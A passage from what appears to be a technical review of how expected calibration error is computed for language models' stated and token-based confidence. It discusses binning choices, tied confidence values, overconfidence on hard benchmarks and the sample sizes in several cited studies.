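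A simple alternative is to group answers by their stated confidence, with all the answers at 90% in one group and all those at 95% in another. This requires no bin edges and gives an ECE of 0.104. Any binning that keeps equal values together can only merge these groups, so its ECE can't be higher. Grouping by value also works well when confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers. With ten repeats, the share that agrees is always a multiple of 0.1, so every share strictly between 0 and 1 falls on an edge between two of the ten bins.

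Equal-mass bins don't solve the problem, because they can split answers with the same confidence. In the example, ten bins of 100 would split the 400 answers at 90% into four groups, and the order of the answers in the file could determine which group each answer goes in. If the correct answers came first at each confidence value, ECE would be 0.146.

### How few values the models use

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how often such ties occur. They asked six models to answer questions and to state an integer confidence from 0 to 100. The questions were 1,000 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. These are averages over the three sets:

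| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Share of the three commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 permitted values. When answers cluster at 90, 95 and 100, most of the ten bins are empty or nearly so. If the top bin includes 90, almost all answers fall into it, and ECE measures little more than the overall signed gap.

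Grouping answers by stated confidence can also inflate ECE when some values are rare. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 stated 23 different confidence values, and the 20 rarest accounted for about 170 answers in total. If accuracy on those answers were near 70%, noise would add about 0.02 to ECE even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Pooling the rare values and keeping the common ones separate could reduce this error.

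Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to the frequency of round numbers in the models' training text. In two models whose token probabilities they could inspect, over 90% of the probability on the five most likely tokens was on multiples of five. Changing the scale didn't remove the clustering. Answers clustered even closer to the top on a scale from 60 to 100, and up to 21% fell clearly outside the permitted range on a scale from 3 to 38.

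They recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on this scale than on the usual one, with an average of 0.82 against 0.76 on a measure adjusted for task difficulty. But every second value on the new scale, such as 18 out of 20, still falls on an edge of the ten bins.

### What rebinning does to these scores

Dai and Wang report that ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their detailed results show a rise from 0.082 to 0.102, or 24%. Another of their tables gives the same ten-bin score as 0.07. Whatever its size, a rise is what one would expect from splitting each bin in half.

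The type of bin mattered more than the number. With ten equal-mass bins, the ECE for GPT-5.2 was 0.051 instead of 0.082. This also weakens Dai and Wang's finding that the 0–20 scale has the lowest ECE. They report that it holds with 10, 15 or 20 bins, but all of those are equal-width. With ten equal-width bins, the 0–20 scale lowers ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick. With ten equal-mass bins, it lowers both by only 0.003, which is too small to mean much with 1,000 questions and no error bars on ECE. The 0–20 scale also separates right from wrong answers better, and that result doesn't depend on these bins.

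Some other models are much more overconfident. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100% on 66% of the questions and got 83% of those right. Its accuracy over all questions was 82%. If its mean confidence on the remaining third was at least 77%, then its overall mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 0.10, so its ECE was at least 0.10 with any choice of bins.

### A sweep instead of fixed bins

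Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small open models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. ECE depends on both the number of bins and how the confidences spread across them, so they replaced fixed bins with the sweep estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. They took confidences from token probabilities, so ties were much less of a problem than with stated numbers.

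On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty. But Moore and colleagues tried many measures on about 420 questions, so the best score will look better than a typical one. Comparing model versions is more informative. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions worsened calibration on many measures but improved it on some when the models wrote free answers.

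They also conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people, whose errors on the same questions ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. That comparison isn't fair, because the human figures average the absolute gap on each question, so errors can't cancel as they do within a bin.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report much larger errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They tested models on 2,500 very hard academic questions and asked for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. They measured root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the version with squared gaps that Roelofs and colleagues also used. The code comes from earlier work on image classifiers. *AugMix* (2019), which gives the same formula, sorts the predictions by confidence and divides them into bins of 100 predictions each. *AssertBench* (2025) changes the bin size to 50, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026)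 changes it to 40 when it runs the exam's released code on 398 proof problems.

The eight models in the main results had accuracies of 2.7% to 13.4% and RMS errors of 0.73 to 0.89, without error bars. Errors this large can't come from the choice of bins, even though the results don't include mean confidence. No gap exceeds 1, so the average absolute gap is at least the square of the RMS error. Underconfidence can account for no more of that average than the overall accuracy, since a bin's accuracy can't exceed its confidence by more than the accuracy itself. Therefore

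$$\text{signed gap}\;\ge\;(\text{RMS error})^2-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

The right-hand side is 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1, which has an RMS error of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.085. It is higher for the other seven models, so all eight would have an ECE of at least about 0.36 with ten bins or any other number of bins.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, do give mean confidence, for four OpenAI models on the same exam. They also recomputed the error after replacing each stated confidence with a random number:

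| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | RMS error | RMS error, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.203 | 0.55 | +0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| o4-mini | 0.181 | 0.77 | +0.59 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 0.134 | 0.96 | +0.83 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| o1 | 0.080 | 0.93 | +0.85 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The signed gaps don't depend on bins, so the overconfidence is real. The RMS errors look slightly too low, since an RMS error can't be smaller than the signed gap, and the random baseline for o1 should be about 0.51, not 0.45. The code may have skipped the most confident few percent of the answers, which would lower both figures in roughly this way, but this is only a guess. The discrepancies are small compared with the gaps.

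o3's expected calibration error is less than half of o1's, mainly because o3 stated lower confidence. Han and colleagues found that o3's stated confidence was not significantly better than random confidence, and that o3 was barely more accurate when it stated higher confidence.

The exam also makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. On a test made up of those 200, it would be overconfident by 0.80.

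On GSM8K, where all four models were right about 96% to 97% of the time, o1 stated 100% confidence almost every time and had a calibration error of only 0.04. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* warns about such cases, where uniformly high confidence gets a good score because the questions are easy. On the same problems o3 was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.84 and an error of 0.24. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 0.09 and accuracy barely changed, so for a model like this the wording of the prompt can affect the error far more than the bins do.

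### Close comparisons between methods

Some differences in ECE between methods for language models are also large enough to remain when the number of bins changes. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) scores Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, a set of maths problems, with 10, 20 and 30 bins. With all three bin counts, the ECE is 0.457 when token probabilities are averaged over the whole response and 0.320 when they are multiplied. The maximum calibration error is much less stable, rising from 0.600 to 0.720 when the probabilities are averaged.

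*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a model that is underconfident in every filled bin, so its ECE is 0.21423 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and also with equal-mass bins. The model's documentation had reported nearly the same ECE but interpreted it as overconfidence, so users who relied on that interpretation would have lowered confidence scores that were already too low.

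The result is much less stable when both methods are fairly well calibrated. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 842 questions to compare recalibrated stated confidence with a probe, which reads confidence from the model's internal activity. With 15 bins, ECE is 0.0366 for stated confidence and 0.0500 for the probe. With 10 bins, the values are 0.0326 and 0.0338, so the difference shrinks from 0.0134 to 0.0012. A calibrated method would have an ECE of about 0.025 to 0.036 from noise alone if its answers filled five to ten bins evenly.

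Stated confidence has the best ECE in that comparison partly because it stays near the base rate of 28% and is rarely high. The probe has a better Brier score (0.1524) than stated confidence (0.1713), and agreement among answers has a better one still (0.1465). The Brier score is probably the better guide for choosing between these methods here.

Sample sizes and error bars vary a good deal between these studies:

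| Work | Confidence | Bins | Questions | Error bars on the calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | Stated | 10 equal-width, with other checks | 817 to 1,319 per set | None |
| Moore and colleagues | Token probabilities | Sweep | About 420 to 14,000 per set | None |
| Phan and colleagues | Stated | Sorted by confidence | 2,500 | None |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Stated | 10 equal-width | 200, three times | Standard deviation over runs |
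| *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* | Stated, probe | 10 and 15 equal-width | 842 | None |

The standard deviation in *ConfidenceBench* measures how much a model's answers vary from run to run, not how much the score would change with another 200 questions. With 200 questions, a calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 would have an expected ECE of 0.02 if all its answers fell in one bin and 0.07 if they filled ten bins evenly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score rather than ECE as their main measure. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

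Missing confidence values can distort a comparison too. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* computes ECE only over responses with a valid number. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal or an unreadable response as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving it out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports calibration in more ways than most papers do. Its main results use the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-width bins. It also reports smooth ECE and ECE with equal-mass bins, setting the number of bins to 10, 15 or the cube root of the number of answers, rounded down. The cube-root rule gives ten bins for 1,000 answers and five for 200.
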